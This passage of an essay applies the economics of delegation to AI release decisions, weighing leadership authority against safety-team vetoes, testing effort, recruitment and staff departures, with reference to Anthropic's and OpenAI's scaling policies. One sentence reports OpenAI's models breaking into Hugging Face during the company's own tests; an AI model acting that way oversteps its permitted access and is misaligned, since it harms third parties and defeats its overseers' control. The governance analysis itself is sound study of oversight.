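A delegate can also change how other people behave. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a party can make a threat credible by handing the decision to an agent known to be willing to carry out the threat. A company might use a safety team in the same way. Investors and customers have little reason to pressure a chief executive who cannot order a launch, so delegating may reduce the pressure as well as help the company resist it.

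Competitors may respond less helpfully. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), studied owners who give their managers goals other than profit. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and the profit on each unit is 60 minus their combined output. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 400. If one owner also rewards sales, that firm's manager produces more and the rival cuts back in response, so the first firm earns 450 and the rival earns 225. If both owners reward sales, each firm earns only 288.

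When firms compete on price instead, Fershtman and Judd found that owners prefer managers who keep prices up, because the rival then raises its prices too. The best delegate therefore depends on how rivals react. If they slow down when one company does, a cautious safety team can help that company commercially. If they rush to take its customers, the company would gain more from a delegate who is eager to launch, and it would have to accept a commercial disadvantage to keep the safety team in charge.

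These results also require rivals to believe the arrangement will hold, which they may doubt because a firm might secretly rewrite its manager's contract. Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, found that delegation can remain credible in some structures with several agents, because each agent accepts only terms that account for the others renegotiating theirs. A safety team gets little protection from this effect because it is usually a single agent with a single employer.

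### Can leadership take the decision back?

The best-known objection to delegation is that whoever gives a decision away can also take it back. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the temptation to inflate. A government that would break a promise about inflation would also break a promise to leave the bank alone. Likewise, a chief executive who would give in to pressure over a release could instead overrule the safety team, replace its head or rewrite the policy.

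McCallum also questioned whether delegation is needed. He argued that a central bank can choose not to inflate even if nothing forces it to. Leaders of AI companies can likewise decline to launch a model, but nobody, perhaps including the leaders themselves, can tell in advance which of them will decline.

One reply is that delegation is hard to reverse. Jensen (1997) tested this in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* by adding a penalty for changing the banker's terms. In the example above, inflation falls from 2% to 0.4% if the government gives this penalty a weight of 1 in its loss, the same as inflation. No finite penalty brings inflation to zero. A company that makes it awkward to overrule its safety team should therefore expect fewer bad releases but not an end to them.

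Jensen also found that reversal costs can backfire when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. A government without a delegate may keep its promise because the public will expect high inflation if it cheats. With these numbers, that works if the government values the next period at least 50% as much as the present one. With the reversal cost, it must value the next period at least 83% as much, because the cost reduces inflation even after trust has broken down, so the government has less to lose by cheating.

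Rotondi replied that Jensen had left out the banker's own reputation. If a banker has publicly announced an inflation target and wants to be known for meeting it, the government gains less by changing his terms, so delegation can work if changing them is hard, though not prohibitively so. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* similarly finds that delegation can sustain zero inflation in economies where the government is too impatient to do so alone. At an AI company, a well-known head of safety who would resign over a bad release might play the banker's role.

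Publicity also helps. al-Nowaihi and Levine accept that a government and its central bank may both want to renegotiate, but point out that others can easily see them do it, which puts the government's reputation at stake. Anthropic, for example, must publish any change to its scaling policy by the day it takes effect. But Rotondi also cites an objection by the economists Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff that a government could secretly compensate the central banker for giving way. Similarly, a company could promote a head of safety for cooperating, and this would not appear in any list of policy changes.

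Reversing the delegation can also require the consent of someone under less pressure. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions can slow or prevent a change to the delegation. The corporate equivalent is a rule that only the board may take a decision back from the safety team. This works to the extent that directors care less about the launch than the chief executive does, which may not be the case if they answer to the same investors.

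Perino (2010), in *How delegation improves commitment*, concedes McCallum's point for cases in which the right policy never changes, where a principal may as well commit to the policy directly. When the right policy depends on later information, a delegate who can adapt serves the principal better than a fixed rule, so the principal has more reason to work at making the commitment hold. Release decisions are of this second kind, since nobody can specify in advance which models will be dangerous.

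It may be best to make overruling the team difficult but not impossible. The team with the 0.5% threshold holds back models with an average risk of 1.05%. Leadership under ordinary launch pressure, with B at 3, thinks releasing one of them is worth 1.93. In an emergency that raised B to 10, it would be worth 8.86. If overruling the team carried a penalty of 5 for leadership, through a public explanation and a board vote, leadership would do so only in the emergency. The penalty would deter leadership from overruling the team over small rises in B, real or imagined, but not over a large enough one.

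### What the written policies allow

Anthropic has already dropped a commitment of this kind. Its scaling policy used to require the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that requirement and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company therefore "cannot commit" to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

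When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for it: tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found it is not currently possible to build security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse what it called a "walk-back on pause commitments".

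This could be the commitment problem at work, since leaders relaxed a promise as the time to keep it came closer. It could also be a sensible correction, since RAND's finding is information about what is feasible and Anthropic made the change before any rival had forced it to. The evidence fits both accounts, but it does confirm McCallum's point that a written rule is only as firm as the procedure for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors. The two people whom the rule binds therefore can't loosen it on their own.

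The new policy includes promises that depend on what rivals do and apply to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it can match them. In other cases, Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay and says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Those cases include a close race with a careless rival, when launch pressure is likely to be greatest.

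Anthropic has a procedural check for that situation. Its leaders may justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If this argument is a major part of their justification, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and explain what the company did to encourage regulation.

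This is a good place to require extra consent, because "our rivals will do it anyway" is the excuse a leader under pressure would try first. The check has two weaknesses. The officer makes judgement calls when interpreting the policy, so one of the two people the check restrains may decide whether marginal risk played a "major role". And Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, so the board and the trust may approve a general line of reasoning long before a particular launch.

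OpenAI's clause lets the company adjust its safeguards without extra approval if a less careful competitor releases a model. The company must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The announcement makes it harder for OpenAI to retreat quietly, and the last condition stops it from falling to the competitor's level. But if every careful company adopted the clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful company. Anthropic's promises mostly tie it to its more careful competitors instead. OpenAI may also change its clause when it updates its framework.

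### If rivals release anyway

Binding one company does less good if another will release a similar model regardless. Suppose the rival's model would cause half the same harm. Holding back then prevents a loss of 49.5 instead of 99, so leadership's threshold rises from 1% to about 2%, and leadership would release every model in the running example.

But the rival's model would supply some of the benefit too. If it supplies half, B falls to 0.5 and the threshold returns to 1%. The marginal-risk argument justifies a looser standard only when rivals would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. Companies can easily overlook this, because winning a customer from a rival is a full gain to the company but nearly worthless to the public. Small risks also add up across companies. If five companies each add 0.3 percentage points of risk, each stays below a 1% threshold, but together they add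 1.5 points.

Some harm does not depend on what rivals release. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, and no competitor's launch would have reduced that damage. For risks like this, a company that binds itself gets the full benefit of its caution.

One company's restraint may also influence the others. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, rivals partly follow a cautious company, as in Fershtman and Judd's case of price competition. But his evidence is his own experience of hiring, and a company gives up much less by copying a practice that attracts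 staff than by holding back a finished model.

Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate. Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities, and his November essay proposed laws that would set speed limits for every developer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also disclosed a delay to the company's own training.

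OpenAI reached a similar position the same day. Its proposal, written with Altman and Brockman, is for developers to agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that it can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

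Shared thresholds would reduce the competitive pressure to launch, because a company that held back a model would know that its rivals faced the same test. OpenAI has started to publish its own perplexity results, so others at least have something to compare. OpenAI acknowledges in its proposal that applying the standards will take judgement but does not name anyone to exercise it, so for now each company would in effect assess itself.

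A company close to a threshold would then be tempted to distort the measurements instead. It could gain months by overstating how well it can monitor its model, and outsiders would find that claim harder to check than a perplexity score. Leadership could keep the release decision and still largely bind itself by giving the safety team the final say over the measurement results.

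## What authority does to effort, expertise and recruitment

So far we have assumed that the safety team knows each model's risk without any effort. A real team has to decide how many tests to run and how long to look for ways around the safeguards, and its members have to decide whether to spend years on skills that few other employers need. Leaders can see hours and budgets, but they often can't tell a thorough search from a shallow one. So who decides on releases also affects how hard the team looks, what skills it learns, and who wants to join it.

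### Why a team searches less when leaders can overrule it

Aghion and Tirole designed their model of formal and real authority for this problem. Suppose a company must choose among many packages of safeguards for a new AI model. Most would be useless or ruinous, and nobody yet knows which, so the company won't release the model unless someone learns more. With probability e, the safety team learns how all the packages would perform. More effort raises e but also puts a greater burden on the team. Leadership learns the same thing on its own with probability E.

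Leadership and the team prefer different packages. Leadership gets B from its own favourite and αB from the team's. The team gets b from its own favourite and βb from leadership's. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean closer agreement.

If leadership keeps the decision, it picks its own favourite whenever it knows enough. The team's work then matters only when leadership has learned nothing, so a unit of extra effort is worth (1 − E)b to the team. If the team decides, leadership can't overrule it, so its work always counts. A team that has learned nothing would still accept a suggestion from leadership, so extra effort is worth (1 − βE)b. This is more than (1 − E)b whenever the two sides disagree at all, so the team searches harder when leadership gives up control.

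For a worked example, let B and b both be 1, let the team's cost be e²/2, and let leadership learn the answer half the time whatever happens. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.6, the team chooses an e of 0.5 if leadership decides and 0.7 if the team does. Leadership's expected payoff is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70

if it keeps the decision, and

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

if it delegates. With effort stuck at 0.5, delegation would have cost leadership 0.05 in lost control. The extra effort is worth 0.06, which just covers that. The result is easy to reverse. If α is 0.6, keeping the decision is better, by 0.65 to 0.57. It is also better if leadership can learn the answer 80% of the time, by 0.83 to 0.80. Aghion and Tirole likewise expect principals to keep decisions in areas they already know well.

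A boss can also encourage effort without giving up formal authority. In their model, she always benefits from taking on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because the overload stops her from interfering. Promising to stay away from the office wouldn't work, since she could always come back. She can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. Informal methods like these may be all she has if, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy assert in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. If a safety team doubts leadership's promise to let it decide, the promise will do little to increase the team's effort.

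Leaders who keep control can also end up with less information. If the team knows something that would make it easier for leadership to investigate for itself, it gains by sharing it only when β is greater than e, meaning that it would get more from leadership's favourite than it expects from having its own way. With e at 0.5, the team shares what it knows if β is 0.6 but not if β is 0.4. Well-informed leaders are no threat to a team that holds the decision, and in this model such a team always gains from helping them.

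### A team that can hold a model without testing it

Aghion and Tirole's result depends on both sides agreeing to do nothing when neither has learned anything. Leadership and a safety team may not agree about a release. In the running example, where risks run from 0% to 1.6%, leadership would release an untested model because the average risk of 0.8% is below its threshold of 1%, while a team with a threshold of 0.5% would hold it.

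This team values a release at 1 − 200p. Releasing an untested model is therefore worth −0.6 to the team on average, and holding one is worth nothing. If the team tests models and its decisions are followed, it releases the safest 31.25%, for an average value of 0.156 per model tested. When the team has the final say, it would hold an untested model, so a test is worth 0.156 to it. When leadership decides, and releases any model the team has no results for, a test is worth 0.756 because it also avoids the average loss of 0.6 from an untested release. Suppose again that the effort of testing a share e of models reduces the team's payoff by e²/2.

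| Arrangement | Models tested | Company's gain per model |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership decides and ignores objections without tests | 76% | 0.226 |
| Team decides | 16% | 0.037 |
| Team decides, but can hold only models it has tested | 76% | 0.226 |

The team with the final say does less testing because it is content to hold a model it hasn't tested. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that delegation can reduce an agent's effort if he already knows of an option that he likes and the principal doesn't. They propose ruling that option out in advance or letting the principal veto it. The last line of the table applies the first remedy by forbidding holds on untested models, which restores all of the lost effort.

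The remedy requires leaders to know whether a test took place, even if they can't judge what the result means. Logs of tests and computing time can show them this. If the team could pass off an untested hold as a tested one, a team that only advises would have no more reason to test than one that makes the decision. Leaders would also have to discount every objection, because models held without a test have an average risk of only 0.8%. They would need to believe that the team was testing at least 85% of models before they followed its advice to hold one.

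Authority does increase effort for a stricter team, as Aghion and Tirole predict. If it only advises, a team with a threshold of 0.1% has no reason to test, because leadership would release every model regardless of the results. With the final say, it would test about 3% of models. The company would gain almost nothing from those tests and would lose the 0.200 per model that it gets by releasing everything.

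The incentives would change again if models were more dangerous, with risks of up to 2.4%. Leadership would then also hold an untested model, so the threat of an untested release would disappear. The team with the 0.5% threshold would test about 10% of models, whether it or leadership made the release decision. Those who wanted to launch would have the strongest reason to get a test done, so it would make sense to charge the tests to the product's budget.

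### Advisers who want to change the leader's mind

The adviser in this example works hard to find evidence because without it, leadership will do something the adviser dislikes. Che and Kartik (2009) studied this motive in general in *Opinions as Incentives*. In their model, a decision-maker and an adviser both want to match an action to an unknown state of the world, but they start with different opinions about what that state is. The adviser can work to obtain evidence and can hide it, but can't fake it.

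Take the question of how strict a model's safeguards need to be. Leadership's best guess is 0 on some scale and the team's is μ, and each side's uncertainty about its guess has a variance of 1. A test gives the true answer plus an error, also with a variance of 1, so each side moves halfway from its own guess to the result. Losses are the squared distance from the right answer. If leadership sees the result, the test is worth

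0.5 + μ² − (μ/2)² = 0.5 + 0.75μ²

to the team. The 0.5 is the value of knowing more, which a like-minded team would get too. The rest comes from persuasion. Without the test, the team believes that leadership's choice will be off by μ, and with it, by only half as much. A team that differs from leadership by 1 has two and a half times as much to gain from the test as a team that agrees.

If the team makes the decision, the persuasion term disappears. The team would act on its own opinion with or without the test, so the test is worth only 0.5 to it. Che and Kartik call this complacency and present it as a correction to Aghion and Tirole. They find that when both sides see any test result, a decision-maker whose adviser holds a different opinion always does better to keep control of the decision. Their result supports hiring advisers who disagree with the decision-maker, but not delegating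 to them.

When only the adviser sees the result, he has a second motive to work hard. An adviser with an opinion tends to hide findings that contradict it. The decision-maker knows this, so when the adviser reports nothing, she suspects he is hiding something and moves away from his view. A cautious safety team that reports nothing looks as if it got a reassuring result and hid it, so it works harder to have something to report.

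An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker does hide some findings, but Che and Kartik prove that when the disagreement is small, the adviser's extra effort helps the decision-maker more than the hidden findings hurt her. The best adviser therefore disagrees with her at least somewhat. If she delegates the decision, she should choose someone who agrees with her, but she does better still by keeping the decision and choosing an adviser who disagrees slightly.

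A safety team can expect evidence to persuade leadership only if it thinks harm is more likely than leadership does. In Che and Kartik's model, if both sides see the results, a difference in values alone gives the team no extra reason to test. An adviser who agrees with leadership about everything values the test at 0.5. One who differs by 0.5 in both values and beliefs, in the same direction, values it at 0.94. One who wants stricter safeguards by 0.5 but expects the results to point 0.5 the other way values it at only 0.44, because the test will probably weaken the case for caution.

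That distinction is clearer when the decision is on a sliding scale than when the only options are release and hold. The team in the running example differed from leadership only in how much it cared about harm, and it still had a strong reason to test, because a bad result would change the decision from release to hold.

### A delegate with more doubts than the leader

In Che and Kartik's model, effort changes only the chance of obtaining one particular piece of evidence. Real testers also choose what to investigate. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) suspect that, given this choice, an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker would gather different evidence from a like-minded adviser, but not necessarily more. A safety team that expected trouble with biological weapons might spend its whole budget on that risk and miss a weakness elsewhere.

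In one model, the agent chooses what to learn. The simplest version has two possible states, two actions and a cost c for finding out the truth. Suppose a correct action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An agent who is 90% sure that an AI model is safe expects to be right 90% of the time without checking, so he will investigate only if c is at most 0.1. An agent who is 60% sure will investigate if c is at most 0.4. An agent who starts with more doubt is therefore willing to investigate at a higher cost.

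In the full version, the agent can buy any kind of evidence, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. He then concentrates on being right in the state he thinks more likely, which may not be what the principal wants. If the principal thinks a model is safe with probability m, her best delegate is one who starts with the probability

√m / (√m + √(1 − m)).

A leader who is 90% sure should therefore appoint someone who is 75% sure. The table shows why, for one particular cost of learning.

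| Delegate's initial confidence that the model is safe | Safe models released | Unsafe models held | Correct decisions, by the leader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.7% | 53% | 95.0% |
| 75% | 98.5% | 84% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 95.0% |

A delegate who shares the leader's confidence misses nearly half of the unsafe models, because he seldom thinks looking for them is worth the effort. A delegate with no initial opinion catches almost all of them but holds back too many safe ones. When the disagreement is more extreme, the leader can be better off without the delegate. For example, a leader who is 70% sure of one answer would do better to act without any evidence than to rely on some delegates who are about 80% sure of the other.

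This model treats a false release and a false hold as equally bad, so the percentages don't apply directly to AI releases. It still seems sensible to follow the general advice and pick someone who is less sure than leadership that an AI model is safe, but who isn't sure it's dangerous. Ilinov and colleagues find that it makes no difference whether this person decides or only recommends, because the principal does best to follow the recommendation. So a company can get the benefit of a more doubtful safety team without delegating the decision to it.

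### Who bothers to become an expert

Becoming good at testing takes years, far more effort than any single test, and the knowledge is worth little outside the job. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Gailmard and Patty asked why government officials would invest in this kind of expertise. They call officials who care about what policy the government adopts "zealots" and those who care only about pay "slackers". The terms don't imply that zealots are fanatical or that slackers are bad at their jobs.

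The model has two periods. In each, the legislature sets the range of policies an official can choose from, and a wider range means more discretion. The outcome depends on the policy and on a random shock, which only an expert can foresee. The legislature wants the outcome at zero, and officials called zealots want it somewhat to one side. Officials can put effort into becoming experts in the first period, and can then leave for a better-paid job outside. The legislature can't pay them for expertise or make binding promises about how much discretion they will have later.

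Slackers gain nothing from expertise under these rules, so they never acquire it, and they all leave after the first period. Zealots can gain from it, but only if they have some say over policy. The legislature has no reason to give discretion to officials who know no more than it does, but it benefits from letting an expert use what she knows, even if she bends the result a little towards her own preference. Zealots foresee that expertise will earn them discretion. Discretion is therefore a reward that costs no money and that slackers wouldn't want.

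Job security matters because some of the reward for building expertise comes later. Suppose that learning a company's test systems thoroughly takes effort equivalent to 1.2, and that a year of well-informed influence over releases is worth 0.9 to someone who cares about them. In the second year she could earn 0.1 more elsewhere. If she left, there would be an even chance that her replacement cared as much and learned the job as well, so her staying is worth only 0.45, or 0.35 after the lower pay. Learning the systems therefore brings her 0.9 in the first year, plus 0.35 times the chance that she can keep her job. The total is 1.25 if her job is completely secure, which is enough to justify the effort, but only about 1.08 if she has a 50% chance of keeping it. The effort is worthwhile for her only if that chance is at least 86%.

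By this reasoning, the one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group give members little reason to learn anything that is useful only in that role, unless leadership routinely reappoints them. The reasoning also implies, oddly, that if 80% of possible replacements cared about releases, the investment would bring only 0.98 even with complete security, because each committed person could leave the hard work to the next one.

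Gailmard and Patty find that either officials have no discretion, learn nothing and move on, or the zealots become experts and stay. The legislature never gets neutral experts who faithfully carry out its wishes. "The legislature can have either politicized competence or none at all," they write. Having none is sometimes better, for instance if the officials' aims are very far from the legislature's or the work involves little uncertainty. In their 2004 draft, they add that the principal should offer just enough control to make learning worthwhile. Making an official dictator of her policy area for a year would certainly get her to study it, but it would give her far too much control.

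If the same logic applies to safety teams, a company that wants real expertise has to accept some disagreement and give the experts influence. How closely safety staff actually resemble zealots is an empirical question, but three of the model's assumptions look doubtful for an AI company regardless.

Companies can pay for expertise with bonuses and shares as well as salaries, which weakens the link between expertise and strong views. These rewards work badly, though, if leaders can't tell who has become good at judging danger. The model also assumes that officials who care about policy disagree with the legislature. Gailmard and Patty accept that neutral competence is possible if they agree, because officials who care would then learn the job and use their knowledge as the legislature wants.

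The third doubtful assumption is that expertise is worth little to other employers. *Public Sector Personnel Economics* (Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) extends the model to skills that outsiders will pay for. It compares two bureaus of the US Treasury. Staff who run bond auctions have skills that few private firms need, and 4.6% of them left government service in 2011. Bank examiners learn skills that banks value highly, and 8.7% of them left. When skills are portable, slackers acquire them too and then leave to sell them, while zealots stay. AI safety researchers are probably more like the bank examiners, because rival companies compete to hire them. A company could then have plenty of neutral experts among its newer staff, while its most experienced people were the ones with strong views.

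In their model, Cameron and colleagues also let the boss build her own capacity to review her staff's proposals. More review gives her more control, but it makes staff work less hard and learn less. They conclude that an agency can't escape this trade-off, however well it designs its pay and promotions. An AI company faces a similar trade-off when it sets up a second team to catch the first team's errors, because the first team may then have less reason to avoid them.

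If people work hard because they care, a principal may want employees who care more than she does. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that bureaucrats should therefore be biased, sometimes towards the people they deal with and sometimes against them. For a range of agencies, hostile officials produce better results. A safety team's nearest equivalent to clients is the staff who want their model released, so a team slightly hostile to launches could serve the company better than a neutral one.

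But Prendergast also finds that the right people won't necessarily apply. The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* predicts that applicants will tend to fall into two separate groups. For a safety team, these might be people alarmed by the models and people who want them released faster. A company that hired whoever was keenest could end up with either. It has to choose between them, and its choice may depend on how much power the job carries.

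### Who gets a post with a veto

In *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a writer who posts as Akash reviewed the first version of the company's rules and found that they gave essentially all power to leadership. He proposed that the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team, which evaluated models for dangerous capabilities, should each be able to veto a model's development or release.

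A reader replied that the proposal may be a good one but has a less obvious drawback. If a job carries a veto, this will strongly affect who gets it. The choice is then between one person with a veto and a different person without one, who might understand the risks better or be more independent or more cautious. The reader would prefer someone who finds problems and must persuade others to someone who could block a release but finds nothing wrong.

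The argument only works if leadership makes the appointment, as it does at OpenAI, or at least has a large say in it. Giving the Safety Advisory Group's current chair a veto would not immediately change who holds the post, but leadership could choose someone more agreeable when the one-year term ended.

Giving the post a veto also changes whom leadership should want in it. Che and Kartik's results suggest that a decision-maker who keeps control gains from an adviser with a somewhat different opinion, whereas one who delegates should look for someone who agrees with her. A chief executive who followed this advice would give the veto to someone like-minded, as the reader feared, even without bad intentions. Anthropic's choice of a co-founder as Responsible Scaling Officer fits the pattern, but it is a single case, and companies often give senior posts to insiders whether or not those posts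 carry a veto.

Leadership also has to be able to tell beforehand which candidates would be difficult. This is easy with researchers who have published their views on AI risk for years and harder with those who have kept quiet. Candidates who want power over releases have a reason to keep quiet.

The weakest step is the assumption that whoever would use a veto freely also finds the most problems. Che and Kartik give some reason to expect this, because people who disagree with leadership have more to gain from evidence. But their argument concerns advisers, and giving the same person a veto removes some of the motive to search, as it did for the team that could hold models without testing them. Leadership surely also trusts some careful investigators because they seldom object without good cause.

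Even if all of this is true, a probing adviser is better than a more agreeable person with a veto only if leaders listen to her. Suppose she finds 80% of serious problems and persuades leaders to act on three-quarters of them. She then stops 60% of dangerous releases. The person with the veto finds half of the problems and blocks every release in which he finds one, so he stops 50%. If launch pressure meant that leaders acted on only half of the problems the adviser found, she would stop 40%, and the veto would be better. The argument for an adviser is therefore most persuasive for companies whose leaders can resist launch pressure, but these companies also need a veto least.

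Another problem with the comparison is that it assumes the better candidate would accept a post without power and stay in it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, authority helps attract people to a job, so a principal who hands over decisions that matter a great deal to the agent can recruit more easily or pay less. Gailmard and Patty's zealots won't learn the job without the prospect of discretion, and they leave for better pay if they never get it. After leadership ignores three of her reports, an expert may well conclude that she could do more good elsewhere. A company that withholds the veto to attract a more probing person could lose that person within a year or two and be left with someone who doesn't find problems and can't block a release.

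Both sides of this argument assume that leadership appoints the safety officer. If the board made the appointment, or could at least prevent leadership from removing the officer, leadership would have less chance to fill the post with an ally. A longer term would also help, because it would delay the next appointment and give the officer time to benefit from learning the job.

The company can also give the veto and the investigation to different people, as OpenAI already does to some extent with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. Leadership risks less by appointing a chair who is likely to challenge it if the group has no veto, and any contest over who holds the veto takes place on the board. But the committee can only act on problems it hears about, so the group would have to report its findings directly to the directors, including any risks that leadership had decided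 to accept.

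## How far safety teams resemble politically motivated staff

Gailmard and Patty were writing about government officials when they argued that only people who care about policy will become experts. Safety staff at AI companies resemble those officials in some ways, but they have less job security, can more easily leave for a rival, and often own shares in the company whose models they judge.

### Three meanings of "politically motivated"

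Calling an employee politically motivated may mean only that she cares about her organisation's decisions and not just her pay and career. It may also mean that she belongs to a party or movement, or that she uses her position for ends her employer doesn't share, for example by exaggerating a risk to stop a release. An employee can fit any of these descriptions without fitting the others. A tester might care deeply about keeping a model from helping poisoners but have no interest in any movement. A lifelong activist might still report every test result accurately.

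The arguments about effort require only that staff care about the decision. Staff can care more without being stricter, because a release threshold depends on the ratio of benefit to loss, while effort depends on the size of both. For example, suppose a safety team shares leadership's threshold of 1% and advises leaders who release any untested model. If the team values a safe release at 1 and serious harm at −99, as leadership does, a test is worth 0.1125 to it. With the same cost of effort as in the earlier examples, it tests 11% of models. If it cares five times as much about both outcomes, it is still unbiased because its threshold stays at 1%, but it tests 56% of models, and the company's gain rises from 0.213 to 0.263 per model.

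Membership of a movement matters if it means staff have made up their minds about a model before testing it or want to please people outside the company. Membership is easier for outsiders to observe than either of these, at least in government, because many American voters register with a party.

Whether leaders should treat a safety team as a possible adversary, by auditing its reports and tightly limiting what it can block, depends on how likely its members are to misuse their position. The movement they belong to is only weak evidence of that. Leaders might reasonably guess from it that the team has a low threshold for objecting to a release, but they can allow for that when they read its advice, which is much easier than allowing for a false report.

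### Safety staff and civil servants compared

| | US federal civil servants | Safety staff at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for outcomes beyond pay | Work slightly better under a president of their own party | Some have given up jobs or money; nobody has measured how many would |
| Outside audience | Political parties | A loose movement without a membership list |
| Job security | Strong legal protection | Little, apart from protection for whistleblowers |
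| Leaving | Uncommon, even under an opposing president | Easier, because rivals compete to hire them |
| Financial stake | Pay is not tied directly to performance | Shares, often worth a great deal |
| Checking their judgement | Possible where work has a measurable result, such as a contract's final cost | Hard, because serious harm is rare and a held model has no record |

The best evidence that safety staff care about more than pay is that some have risked large financial losses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let former staff keep their vested shares.

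Charitable pledges are weaker evidence. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The pledge is *"Voluntary, revocable"*, in the words of Canelakes's (2026) title. Even a donor who keeps the pledge may plan to fund malaria nets, which reveals little about how much risk he would accept from an AI model.

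Many people in AI safety have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of time and money do the most good. Some of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, recalls that he and Dario Amodei, as students, spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. But the movement has no register of members comparable to a voter roll, so outsiders can't count the safety staff who belong to it or test whether they judge models differently from their colleagues.

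An outside audience could still affect decisions. Suppose a team shares leadership's 1% threshold, but holding a model earns its members approval from friends and former colleagues that they value half as much as a safe release. They will then release a model only if 1 − 100p is more than 0.5, which lowers their threshold to 0.5%. Approval from colleagues inside the company, many of whom want to launch, could easily raise the threshold instead.

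Safety teams differ most from civil servants in job security. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched US federal personnel records for 1997 to 2019 with voter registration records. About 80% of political appointees were Democrats under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and about 30% under Bush and Trump. Among career civil servants, who hold nearly all the jobs, a change of president made almost no difference to the party mix, and supporting the president's party had no meaningful effect on pay.

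Safety staff are closer to political appointees than to career officials, because a chief executive can usually dismiss or reassign them. A president inherits thousands of career officials he would never have picked, but a chief executive whose safety team disagrees with him has either chosen to keep its members or can't find anyone as good.

### Leaving, and saying why

Spenkuch and colleagues found no meaningful rise in departures from the civil service as a whole when the presidency changed hands, although departures rose among senior career executives in the last quarter of the Obama administration. The researchers suggest that most officials value a long career in government more than they dislike serving one president, and that some stay to influence policy from within.

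Safety researchers have better alternatives. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who together led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and by the end of the month he had joined Anthropic. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left and found the pace of AI development terrifying. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter in February 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that the leading companies weren't doing enough about it.

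These cases show that some staff will leave and criticise a former employer in public, but they don't show how common serious disagreement is, because people who leave quietly, or stay and argue, rarely make the news. The companies have also grown very fast. Anthropic had just over 800 employees when it bought back shares from staff in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By September 2026 it had about 5,300. If the same share of staff had left each year, the number leaving annually would have risen more than sixfold without staff becoming any less happy.

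Departures also tend to make the remaining team agree with leadership more if the people who most often lose arguments leave first. An outsider might see fewer disputes over releases and conclude that the models had become safer.

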